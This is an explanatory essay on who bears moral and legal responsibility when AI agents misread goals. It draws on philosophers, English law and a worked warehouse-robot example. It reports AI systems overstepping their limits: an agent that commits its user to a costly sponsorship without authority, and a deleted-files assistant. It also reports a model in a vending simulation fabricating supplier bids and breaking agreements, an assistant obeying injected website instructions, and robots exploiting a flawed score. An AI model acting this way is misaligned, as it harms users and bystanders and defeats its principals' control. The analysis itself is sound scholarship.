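# Who is responsible when an AI agent misreads its goal and causes harm

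## What a responsibility gap is, and how an agent misreads a goal

A responsibility gap is a harm that it seems someone should answer for, although no one meets the conditions for being held responsible. The idea comes from the philosophy of technology and concerns machines that are given a goal and work out for themselves how to reach it. Andreas Matthias coined the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). One of the paper's examples is a toy robot dog that can adjust how it walks to improve its performance. The dog learns by experiment to gallop, which makes its battery last longer. While galloping around a flat, it collides with a small child and injures him. Galloping improved the measure the dog was optimising, but nobody had asked it to gallop or wanted the child hurt. The question is whether the parents are responsible because they switched the dog on, the manufacturer is responsible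 because it sold a dog that could learn, or no one is.

That question has a moral part, whether anybody deserves blame, and a legal part, whether anybody must compensate the child or face prosecution. Matthias mostly treats the two together, but their answers differ often enough that it is useful to separate them.

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps towards it with little human direction. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The words "agent" and "principal" come from the law of agency. For example, when a landlord (the principal) authorises an estate agent to let a flat, what the estate agent does within that authority binds the landlord. The developer builds or trains the AI system, and the deployer puts it to use and gives it access and tasks.

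A company can have more than one of these roles and can share a role with other companies. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a healthcare provider that uses a diagnostic system. A contractor adapted the system from another company's general-purpose model, with help from a specialist data firm. The provider is the deployer, and the other firms are all developers of some kind. More than one party can also direct the same agent. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a user's request to an AI agent is placed within instructions the developer has already written. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews one test for identifying the principal, based on how involved each party is, what power of supervision it has and whether it can control the agent directly.

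The analogy with human agents fails in an important respect, because an AI agent cannot owe anyone a duty, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes. An estate agent owes the landlord loyalty and care, and the landlord can sue if the agent breaches those duties. When the agent is an AI, some person or company has to owe the duties instead, and much of the argument about responsibility gaps is about which one.

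### Three ways of misreading a goal

An agent's specified objective is what someone told it or trained it to achieve. The intended objective is what its principals wanted, including the limits they left unsaid. An agent misreads its goal when its pursuit of the specified objective departs from the intended one. Misreading in this sense doesn't require the agent to have a mind.

Sometimes the specified objective omits something that matters. The robot dog's objective covered performance and had no term for children.

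Sometimes an agent misinterprets an ambiguous instruction. OpenAI's document on how its models should behave (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

An agent can also understand its goal correctly but pursue it by means its principals would not accept. Andon Labs tests AI models by having them run a simulated vending machine business for a year. In one run, the instruction was to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance, according to BusinessDay's *Claude Opus 4.6 outperforms peers in business simulation*. A later model, Claude Opus 5, set a record average balance of $11,182 by fabricating supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

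No real customer lost money in the simulation, but Sebastian Heyneman did lose money in a case from March 2026 that Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes from the *New York Times*. Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He wanted the agent to get him into Davos, but he had never authorised a sponsorship as a means of doing so.

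These categories overlap. We can describe almost any unacceptable means as an omission; Heyneman's instruction, for example, lacked the words "and do not commit me to spending money". But the categories are still useful because each points to a different human choice. When an objective omits something, we ask who wrote it and what they should have included. When an instruction is ambiguous, the natural complaint is that nobody built the agent to check before it acted. In the Davos case, the most important question is who gave the agent the power to agree to payments.

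Yao would use the agent's log to settle such questions. If a chain of recorded subgoals and actions connects the user's goal to the harmful step, the agent used an unauthorised means. If there is no such chain, the agent has substituted a new goal, and Yao would release the user from all liability.

In a plain malfunction, unlike a misreading, the agent has the right goal and the right plan, but something breaks or slips. OpenAI keeps a separate category for these "execution errors". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains that the category covers only mistakes in carrying out a task that the model has understood. Matthias uses a candle to show how we ordinarily assign responsibility. We hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes, but we hold the user responsible if they burn the house down with a perfectly good one. The galloping dog fits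 neither case, since nothing in it broke and the family used it as one uses a toy dog.

Deliberate misuse is different because someone wants the harm, as when a person sets the dog on a child. OpenAI's category of misaligned goals also includes an assistant that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a website. The assistant pursues the wrong objective, but whoever planted the instructions is an obvious culprit, even if nobody can find them.

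### When a person is morally responsible

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually recognise two conditions for praise or blame, each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person could have influenced the outcome in the relevant way. On one standard reading, this means the person could have done otherwise (*Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what could happen.

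People can be to blame for harm they did not foresee if they should have known about the risk. Suppose John presses a button on the wall of a gym. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems we cannot blame him. But if he threw away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a sign above the button, his ignorance is his own fault. Most philosophers think culpable ignorance does not excuse, at least not completely. The same reasoning applies to a developer who never tested an agent and offers surprise at its behaviour as an excuse.

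Philosophers disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Some hold that John must have believed that an event of exactly this kind, a broken arm, might follow. Others think it is enough if he believed that someone might get hurt. The difference matters a lot for learning machines, because anyone could have foreseen that a robot running around a flat might one day hit a child, even though hardly anyone would have foreseen that a toy dog would start galloping to save its battery.

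### Matthias's argument

Matthias argues from these conditions to the existence of a gap. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has sufficient control over it. Control includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has this control. The operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do. So the operator answers for the machine while it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
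3. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it operates. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation, and often no human can supervise it as it acts.
4. So there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has sufficient control.
5. Therefore it is unjust to hold anybody responsible for those actions.

Matthias adds that society cannot realistically do without such machines. If so, we cannot avoid the gap by banning them.

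The argument depends most on premise 3, which Matthias supports by tracing how programmers have lost control of their products. A traditional programmer writes every statement of a program and can find every error in it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its designer has to infer what it knows from tests. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error, so it has to make errors in order to learn. If it goes on learning after it is sold, it makes errors while customers are using it.

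One of Matthias's examples is a learning lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss a business meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that the lift's waiting times will converge on the best achievable, but it could not have predicted this wait.

The manufacturer did know, though, that some passenger would sooner or later have a bad wait. Matthias replies that a statistical fact about lifts is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't settle who is responsible. This reply takes for granted the demanding reading of the knowledge condition, on which one must foresee the particular harm. Matthias also concedes, in a footnote, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. This is a large concession because it moves the question from what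 the machine did to the human decision to sell it, and many replies to Matthias begin there.

I doubt Matthias would be much troubled by the further objection that many of today's agents, unlike the lift, stop learning after release.

The unpredictability that premise 3 depends on has other sources. As Yao notes, a developer cannot predict which falsehood a language model will produce in response to a new input, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction.

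*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a book chapter that rejects Matthias's conclusion, distinguishes the responsibility gap from two similar problems. In the first, someone is to blame but you will never find out who, as when you step in chewing gum. In the second, many people contributed to the harm and it is hard to work out each person's share. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, for example, the contributors included the ship's designers and the crew member who left the doors open. Matthias makes the stronger claim that no one is responsible for the harm, even in part.

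Veluwenkamp (2025) argues in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced with two others. One covers the difficulty of identifying who is to blame, and the other covers cases in which the wrong people have control.

### Four gaps, not one

So far "responsibility" has mostly meant blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that this meaning is too narrow and that Matthias identified only one of four gaps.

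The gap Matthias found is the culpability gap, in which no one is a fair target of blame. Their example is an avoidable crash involving an automated car. The driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers and the traffic authorities all contributed to the crash, but none of them could individually have predicted or prevented it. They stress that learning machines did not create this gap, since large bureaucracies and corporations have long produced it. The gap matters because people who can count on an excuse have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to be compensated.

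A moral accountability gap occurs when people can no longer explain their conduct to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. This can happen even when nobody has done anything wrong and the diagnosis is correct.

The public accountability gap is the corresponding failure in government. Officials owe citizens an explanation of their decisions, but when an agency automates those decisions, much of the discretion passes to software engineers and data analysts, often at private contractors. Some US states allocated welfare benefits using contractors' systems that failed, and the contractors could not or would not explain why.

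Finally, the active responsibility gap arises when people who design or use AI are unaware of their duty to prevent future harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager who sincerely believes that minimising a product's bad effects is someone else's job.

The distinctions matter for remedies, because a law that makes carmakers pay for every crash would help the victims but not the patient who wants an explanation. They also matter for misread goals. Someone who gives an agent a bank card and an open-ended task without considering what it might buy has already failed in active responsibility, even if the agent buys nothing.

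### What the law asks instead

Lawyers worry about what the Law Commission calls "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for harm that an AI system causes. AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. A claimant therefore needs a person or company to sue, and a legal basis for doing so.

Where no contract settles the matter, the usual basis for liability is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Proving causation ordinarily means showing that the harm would not have happened without the failure, which can be hard when nobody knows why a system did what it did.

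The Law Commission works through a case close to the robot dog, in which a thoroughly tested domestic robot injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody knows whether it malfunctioned and mistook the infant for rubbish, or misread its goal and calculated that the home would stay cleaner with the infant out of the way. The difference does not affect foreseeability, because English law does not require the defendant to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. It is enough that a robot sharing a floor with an infant might somehow hurt the infant, even if the chance was very small. On this point, English law supports the view that general foresight suffices, against Matthias.

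But the family may still lose. If the defendants took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty, so they were not negligent. The Law Commission notes that this is not unique to AI, since many harms leave no one liable. Whether the law should fill a particular gap depends on the purpose of liability.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) sets out a panel of English legal experts' fairly confident view of how these rules apply. According to the summary in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer or deployer had a power to stop the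 misuse and should have used it. Liability can therefore depend on whether the agent misread its goal or someone misused it.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. It applies here mainly to defective products, and a product is defective, roughly, when it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The injured child would have a decent argument that a toy dog that runs children down is defective, however carefully the manufacturer designed it. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that English law allows such claims only where the AI is part of a physical product, so an agent that is purely software probably isn't covered. The European Union's revised rules do cover software.

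Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, such as an employer whose employee injures someone in the course of work. The taskforce rules it out for the acts of the AI itself, because a legal person must have committed the wrong. An employer can be vicariously liable only if a human employee acts wrongfully while using AI.

Yao draws analogies from the same body of law. Someone who hires an independent contractor sets the goal but leaves the method open, and is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. An employer likewise stops being liable when an employee goes on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. Yao compares the Davos agent to the contractor, and an agent that drifts into a new goal to the employee on a frolic. Both comparisons are flawed because a victim can sue a contractor or an employee but not a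 machine. Yao would therefore put the developer, and in some cases the deployer, in the machine's place. That may be good policy, but it doesn't follow from the existing doctrines.

Another approach, attribution, treats the agent's conduct as that of a person or company. A company that presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf may be liable for what the chatbot tells people, although no English legal authority has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement on behalf of a legal person.

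Liability also depends on the kind of loss. The stranded executive and Heyneman both suffered pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. English strict liability covers death, injury and damage to private property, so it would help neither of them. Courts also restrict negligence claims for pure economic loss, mainly to cases where the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. People who lose money because of an agent must therefore often rely on contract.

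Criminal liability is harder to prove, because most offences require a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements sell more investments. No human reads the messages. The company commits the relevant offence only if it knew of a false statement or unreasonably took a known risk of one. A prosecutor may be unable to prove either. Krook describes a harder case, in which an agent with a lawful task hires people online to carry out steps of a crime. The user did not intend the crime, the people hired may not know they are taking part in one, and the agent has no mind and so cannot form an intent.

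### Paying without blame, and blame without paying

Someone can owe compensation without being to blame. Suppose the maker of the robot dog tested it for years, consulted every expert and could not have foreseen the gallop. We would not blame the maker, but if the dog is defective, the maker must still pay for the child's injuries. Similarly, an employer who chose and trained a driver with great care must pay if the driver injures someone in a careless moment.

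As an AI system becomes more autonomous, its developer can become less morally responsible for what it does but more legally liable. Matthias argues that the more a machine does on its own, the less its developer can be responsible for. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's conclusion that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does. Matthias means his claim to cover legal liability as well as blame, so the two views conflict over who should pay. But someone who accepts his claim only about blame can also accept the taskforce's account of who pays.

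The reverse case, in which someone is to blame but owes no compensation, gets less attention. Suppose the owner of Matthias's office tower knew that the lift sometimes stranded people and didn't bother to warn anyone. The owner is plainly to blame for the executive's missed meeting. But the loss is purely financial, so the executive will probably recover nothing unless a contract or some special relationship connects the two. Or suppose someone releases an agent believing it will ruin a rival, and by luck it does no damage. Some philosophers hold that blame depends on what people believe they are doing, and they would blame this person as much as if the plan had worked. But the rival has no claim in negligence because they suffered no loss.

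## A warehouse robot that maximises throughput: is anyone to blame?

This section uses a fictional warehouse, with invented numbers, to apply each philosophical position to the same facts. Robots there carry boxes along aisles that people also use. A developer builds the robots and trains them by reinforcement learning. A warehouse company, the deployer, buys and operates them. A robot scores +1 for each box it delivers and −50 for each collision its bumper records.

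A warehouse robot delivers 60 boxes an hour if it drives slowly near people and 100 if it cuts close to them. Driving slowly hurts nobody, but when a robot cuts close, someone jumps out of its way and falls about once every 2,000 hours. The robot never touches the person, so the bumper records nothing. The robots learn to cut close, and one day a worker called Ana falls and breaks her wrist.

The developer and the company both wanted quick deliveries without injuries. But the specified objective counts only boxes and recorded collisions, so cutting close scores 100 an hour and driving slowly scores 60. To approximate the intended objective, suppose that an injury counts as much as 1,000,000 boxes. One fall in 2,000 hours then subtracts an average of 500 boxes an hour, so cutting close scores 100 − 500 = −400. Driving slowly would still score higher at any weight above 80,000 boxes, because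 cutting close delivers only 40 more boxes an hour, or 80,000 more per fall.

| How the score treats a fall | Driving slowly, per hour | Cutting close, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The bumper misses it (the actual score) | 60 | 100 |
| The bumper records it, at −50 | 60 | 99.975 |
| The bumper records it, at −1,000,000 | 60 | −400 |

The developer needed to fix both the bumper and the penalty. As the middle row shows, a better bumper alone would not have helped, because a penalty of 50 is trivial for an event this rare. Nor would a heavier penalty alone, since the robot loses points only for what the bumper records.

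### The case for a gap

Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to answer for what it does. Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion in *Killer robots*. He asks who would be responsible if a weapon that selects its own targets committed a war crime, and rules out the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine in turn. Their counterparts in the warehouse are the developer, the company and the robot.

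If negligent design caused an autonomous weapon to commit a crime, the programmer is responsible. But if the programmer warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on the risk by using it. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow thinks that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Armies would like to hold the officer responsible, as they do with long-range artillery, where whoever orders the shot accepts the risk that a shell lands off target. Sparrow finds this unfair once the weapon really chooses its own targets. We can hold the machine itself responsible only if we can punish it. Deducting points from a robot's score isn't punishment, because punishment requires a capacity for suffering that we would take seriously.

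Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. Warehouses have no such rule, but part of the reasoning still applies. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what their reasons were. Ana could reasonably ask the same about her wrist injury.

But Sparrow also gives a good reason to doubt that the argument applies to Ana's robot. He concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that we can't always predict what it will do, the analogy with artillery may be close enough for the officer to remain responsible. The warehouse robot seems to be autonomous only in this weaker sense. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's dilemma but stress that it covers very few machines, because a machine must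 be independent enough to choose its own ends and yet unable to suffer. Ana's robot chose only how to pursue a goal the developer had written. The company that sent it down an aisle full of people seems to be in much the same position as an officer who orders artillery fire.

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues for a gap that can arise with a less capable machine. The machine only has to be able to do many things in many settings without human input, as a self-driving car can and a landmine can't. Danaher separates compensation from punishment. The law can compensate Ana through strict liability, vicarious liability or an insurance fund. But Danaher cites psychological and anthropological evidence that people who suffer harm also look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish for it. If neither the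 robots nor their makers deserve punishment, that desire will have no proper target, which is what Danaher calls the retribution gap.

Danaher's gap depends on whether the makers deserve punishment. He thinks they do only if someone intended the harm, or was reckless or grossly negligent about it. Ordinary negligence is not enough. So the company might have been careless, and owe Ana money and an apology, without deserving the punishment she wants. Danaher's gap therefore arises more easily than Matthias's, but it is also narrower, because it can exist when somebody is plainly at fault.

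One way to answer Danaher is to question whether the desire for retribution is justified. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) treats the intuitions behind this desire as deontological, which means roughly that they concern what people deserve or owe, whatever the consequences. The paper then applies a debunking argument, which explains where an intuition comes from in a way that gives us reason to distrust it. This may show that Ana has no good reason to want anyone punished. But it wouldn't make her want it any less, and people often act on desires that philosophers have debunked. Danaher is mainly interested in the social and legal effects of leaving the desire for retribution unsatisfied.

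### Looking for the fault further back

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps do not exist. On their definition, there is a gap when a machine does something for which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. They think this is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.
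3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

Whenever we really can't blame anyone, then, blame was never fitting in the first place.

They also explain why responsibility gaps can seem real. Sometimes we forget that a terrible event can be nobody's fault, as when a sober, careful driver crashes because the sun dazzled them. At other times we overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may have had little control at the moment of the crash, but did have control before getting into the car. Someone else may even be at fault, such as a person who sabotaged the car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish a system's operators, who contribute directly to what it does, from its enablers, who design, build, maintain or regulate it. An autonomous machine has no operators, so we should consider whether its enablers are responsible.

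They would also warn us against comparing the robot to a human forklift driver. The robot can't respond to moral reasons, so a young child is a better comparison. We would blame a driver who raced past Ana like this, but it doesn't follow that the same amount of blame must be left over when a robot does it. When a toddler causes an accident, nobody thinks there is leftover blame that someone else must take.

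The charge of incoherence is weaker than it seems. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility our best theories let us attribute and how much fits our firm intuitions. A theory can fail to match an intuition without being incoherent. Their argument about indirect blame is more useful, and we can test it with numbers.

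In 1947, the American federal judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for negligence in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L (B < P × L). Suppose the company's robots run for a total of 10,000 hours a year, with one fall per 2,000 hours. If a fall costs $80,000 on average, the expected loss from five falls a year is $400,000. Sensors that detect people, so that the robots can slow down for them, would cost $60,000 a year, so under Hand's formula the company is negligent if it doesn't fit them. The sensors would cover their cost even if they prevented only 15% of the falls.

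The company might fairly reply that the sensors are only part of the burden, because robots that slow down deliver fewer boxes. In the worst case each robot loses 40 boxes an hour, which comes to 400,000 boxes a year. Under the formula, the company is still negligent if a box is worth less than 85 cents to it. At 10 cents a box, for example, the full burden is $100,000, but at a dollar a box it is $460,000 and the company is not negligent.

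We should be wary of treating Hand's formula as a test of moral blame. Ana bears the risk while the company keeps the profit, and it is hard to see why more valuable boxes should make it more acceptable to send a robot racing past her. Someone who thinks an employer may not risk injuring workers to raise throughput will find fault at either price. Still, for most plausible values of a box, somebody should have taken precautions under both the legal and the moral test.

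The developer and the company that deployed the robots are both to blame. Anyone at the developer who looked carefully at how the robots were scored could have noticed that the score rewards a robot for passing as close to people as it can without touching them. The company put the robots in shared aisles without asking how they would detect a person. Neither needed to foresee Ana's particular fall to be at fault.

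Peter Königs reaches much the same verdict in a 2022 article, which Champagne (2025) quotes and criticises in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*. Königs holds that if negligent, reckless or malicious behaviour led to the harm, whoever behaved that way is to blame, and the machine's unpredictability is no excuse. He accepts that real responsibility gaps may occasionally arise, but thinks we needn't be too concerned about them.

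Champagne, one of the pair who wrote about automated warfare, thinks it makes no sense to say that there is a responsibility gap but no problem, just as it makes no sense to say that there was a calamity but it bothered nobody. This seems hasty because, as Da Silva points out, a gap could be bad in one respect without being bad overall, and how bad it is may depend on its consequences.

Champagne makes a better objection, that Königs asks engineers to foresee what nobody can foresee. We are used to machines malfunctioning unexpectedly, but an autonomous machine can also surprise us while working properly. That is what happened to Ana, since no part of the robot was broken. But Champagne also holds that only autonomy resembling free will creates a responsibility gap, and that a robot is not truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into the particular act. The manufacturer's input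 here was the score, so Königs is right about the warehouse even by Champagne's standard.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the focus on blame obscures a more practical problem, which they call a control gap. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A robot lacks this ability but can emulate it by behaving as though it had it. A control gap exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate. In practice, the agent then exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk, and the limit on acceptable risk may be stricter for a machine than for a human.

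On this account, the wrong began with the robots' first shift, months before Ana fell. The enablers had a duty to close the control gap, and they would have been to blame for leaving it open even if nobody had ever been hurt. This is an advantage over theories that start from the injury, because a safety inspector can look for a control gap before anyone is hurt.

### Too many people to answer

According to Da Silva, Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility practices other than blame can deal with some apparent gaps in responsibility. One of these is answerability, the duty to give reasons for what one did. Whether or not anyone deserves blame, the company can tell Ana why the robot drove as it did and why it had no sensors. This may be much of what she wants. But as Da Silva notes, an explanation isn't redress, so for someone who wants redress, the gap may remain.

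Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, takes answerability further and concludes that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. Kiener holds that a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. The argument is modelled on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every precaution. It would be appalling if the driver told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he did his best and it wasn't enough.

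Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When we fail to do what we have reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver had a reason to avoid hitting pedestrians, and now that he has hit one, the next best thing includes answering for it.

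Many people in our warehouse meet these conditions, including the engineer who wrote the score, the testers who passed it, the buyer who did without sensors and the manager who laid out the shared aisles. None of them caused Ana's fall alone, but the others' contributions don't excuse any of them. In a similar example from Kiener, a self-driving car crashes because its software speeds up in a brief gap in the fog and its owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither factor would have caused the crash without the other, but the software designer and the owner are both answerable for it.

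This abundance creates a dilemma, because it is impractical to make everyone answer, but Kiener thinks that singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. I think Kiener overstates the second problem, at least for the warehouse. Kiener allows that people who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. If so, starting with the engineer who set the penalty at 50 and the buyer who did without sensors is not arbitrary.

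Defenders of responsibility gaps will object that what is missing is someone to blame, not someone to answer for the harm. Kiener replies that once we have a fair system for making people answer, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault. Many victims would disagree. But anyone who says that a gap in blame alone is a serious moral problem now has to explain what blame would add.

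A company may also do wrong even though each of its members has an excuse. Suppose the company will put robots in shared aisles only if the aisles are wide enough, the staff have had training and the bumpers are reliable. A committee of three votes on each condition separately. Each member doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, and the company deploys the robots even though every member thought the plan unsafe. Da Silva retells a case with this structure from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who concludes that we must hold the group itself responsible.

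Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap from AI always reduces to one of two older problems: either many people each contributed to the harm, or we must accept that a collective can be responsible. In the committee's case, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would probably suggest also looking at whoever designed the voting procedure, since it can approve what every voter thinks is unsafe.

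### If nobody could have foreseen the shortcut

The original case is too easy to settle, because someone who carefully read the score the robots maximise could have predicted trouble. To find a real gap in responsibility, we have to suppose that the developer and the company took every reasonable precaution and still had no idea that the robots would make people fall.

Ignorance of this kind depends partly on how much testing the developer pays for. If falls happen independently and at a constant rate of one per 2,000 hours, a 500-hour trial among people would have about a 78% chance of recording no falls. The developer would need a trial of about 6,000 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even among developers careful enough to run that longer trial, about one in twenty would see none.

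Even this developer may still be to blame. At $60,000 a year, the sensors are worth buying if we expect at least one fall every 13,000 hours or so, even ignoring lost deliveries. A trial of 6,000 hours without a fall can't rule out that rate. When a precaution is this cheap, only an enormous trial could justify skipping it. So the developer's ignorance is blameless only if it hadn't imagined that falls could happen, rather than merely thinking them rare. That is hard to believe of a machine that drives fast past people, but some future agent may well find a shortcut that its developer hadn't imagined. We will assume that this is what happened with Ana's robot.

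Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that her fall was then a blameless accident, so there is no missing blame. That seems right, but it creates a problem for their account of control gaps. They hold that a blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risk, and that a machine's control gap is due to a failure by its enablers. But robots that make five people fall every year surely pose an unacceptable risk, whatever anyone knew. So there seems to be a control gap here for which no enabler is at fault. Perhaps they could say that the enablers failed in their duty but have an excuse. The concept of a control gap would then still help us identify what needs fixing, but not whom to blame.

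For Kiener, the developer and the company still owe Ana an answer, as the lorry driver does. Gong (2025) would go further and allocate responsibility to people who intentionally and voluntarily did something that made the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally from doing it. The company's owners are obvious candidates, since they gave up control over how the robots move in the hope of delivering more boxes. This principle is attractive for deciding who should bear the cost, but less convincing for deciding who is to blame, because there is nothing wrong with giving up control for profit when every sign suggests that it is safe.

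The company also can't plead ignorance for long. At 10,000 hours a year, someone falls about every ten weeks. Once the company has heard about Ana, it knows what its robots can do, and if it changes nothing, it is to blame for the next fall. Someone might even deserve punishment by Danaher's standard, because knowingly running such a risk looks reckless. The gap therefore covers only the first fall, or the first few if nobody reports them. The bumper won't register them, so the company needs another way to detect them.

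### Accepting responsibility before or after the harm

Champagne and Tonkens propose that when nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody could volunteer to be. Under what they call "blank check" responsibility, a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous machine does. Only the agreement connects that person to the machine's acts, but some relations exist only because people make them, as the word "chair" refers to chairs only because we use it that way. Imposing responsibility on someone at random would be scapegoating, but Champagne and Tonkens think informed consent makes it fair. They see the arrangement as an exchange in which the person gets the prestige of high office and gives up some freedom. In the warehouse, a director might agree to answer for the robots' actions before they arrive.

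Da Silva reports a dilemma that Kiener has raised for proposals of this kind. If the director has done nothing wrong, she isn't blameworthy, and it is hard to see how a signature could make her so. If she has done something wrong, we can blame her without the signature. I think this is a good objection if the aim is to fill a gap in blame.

Signing could still be useful, because a director who has promised to face the consequences has a strong reason to ask about the $60,000 sensors before the robots start work. In the later paper, Champagne similarly argues that companies will make safety a priority, or severely limit their use of AI, only if they publicly accept real consequences beforehand.

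Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have argued that people can also take responsibility after the harm, by declaring that they do. One objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now replies that there was responsibility all along, because many people were already answerable. When the director takes responsibility, she permits others to hold her in particular answerable, so singling her out is no longer arbitrary. This solves half of the dilemma about abundance and gives Ana someone to talk to.

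The remedy has limits. Enoch doesn't think one can choose to accept blame, so a gap in blame would remain. The company might also replace its chief executive between the fall and the apology, and Da Silva doubts whether a new chief executive can genuinely apologise for conduct they played no part in.

### Meaningful human control

None of these declarations changes how the robots drive, but meaningful human control is meant to prevent harm as well as to keep someone responsible. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven wrote the standard philosophical account of the idea in 2018, and it sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that apply where it is working. The tracing condition requires that we can trace what the system does to at least one human who understands it and their own responsibility for it.

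The warehouse robots fail the tracking condition. Ana's presence in an aisle is a moral reason to slow down, but the robots drive the same way whether or not a near miss could make her fall. To meet the condition, the developer would have to make the two repairs we identified at the start, giving the robots a way to detect people and a score that takes their safety into account.

Tracing might also fail, even if the company appoints a floor manager with a stop button. If nobody has told her that the robots don't register falls, she has no reason to press it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain that meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system works and how they can influence it in light of the relevant reasons, not just to supervise it. The floor manager would need reports of falls and near misses, and the power to slow the robots down.

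A system can meet one condition without the other. An engineer might know that the score doesn't count falls and approve it anyway. We could then easily trace the harm to the engineer, but Ana would still break her wrist, so having someone to blame doesn't solve the problem. Khomkhunsorn (2025) similarly argues in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that AI leaves no gap in culpability but does leave gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

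Sparrow doubts that human oversight of weapons would last, because combat is getting faster and a weapon that must wait for a human to approve each shot will lose to one that needn't wait. Similarly, a warehouse company whose managers approve every manoeuvre will lose business to a rival whose robots deliver 100 boxes an hour. This is a serious objection to requiring approval for individual actions, but a weaker objection to other ways of closing a control gap.

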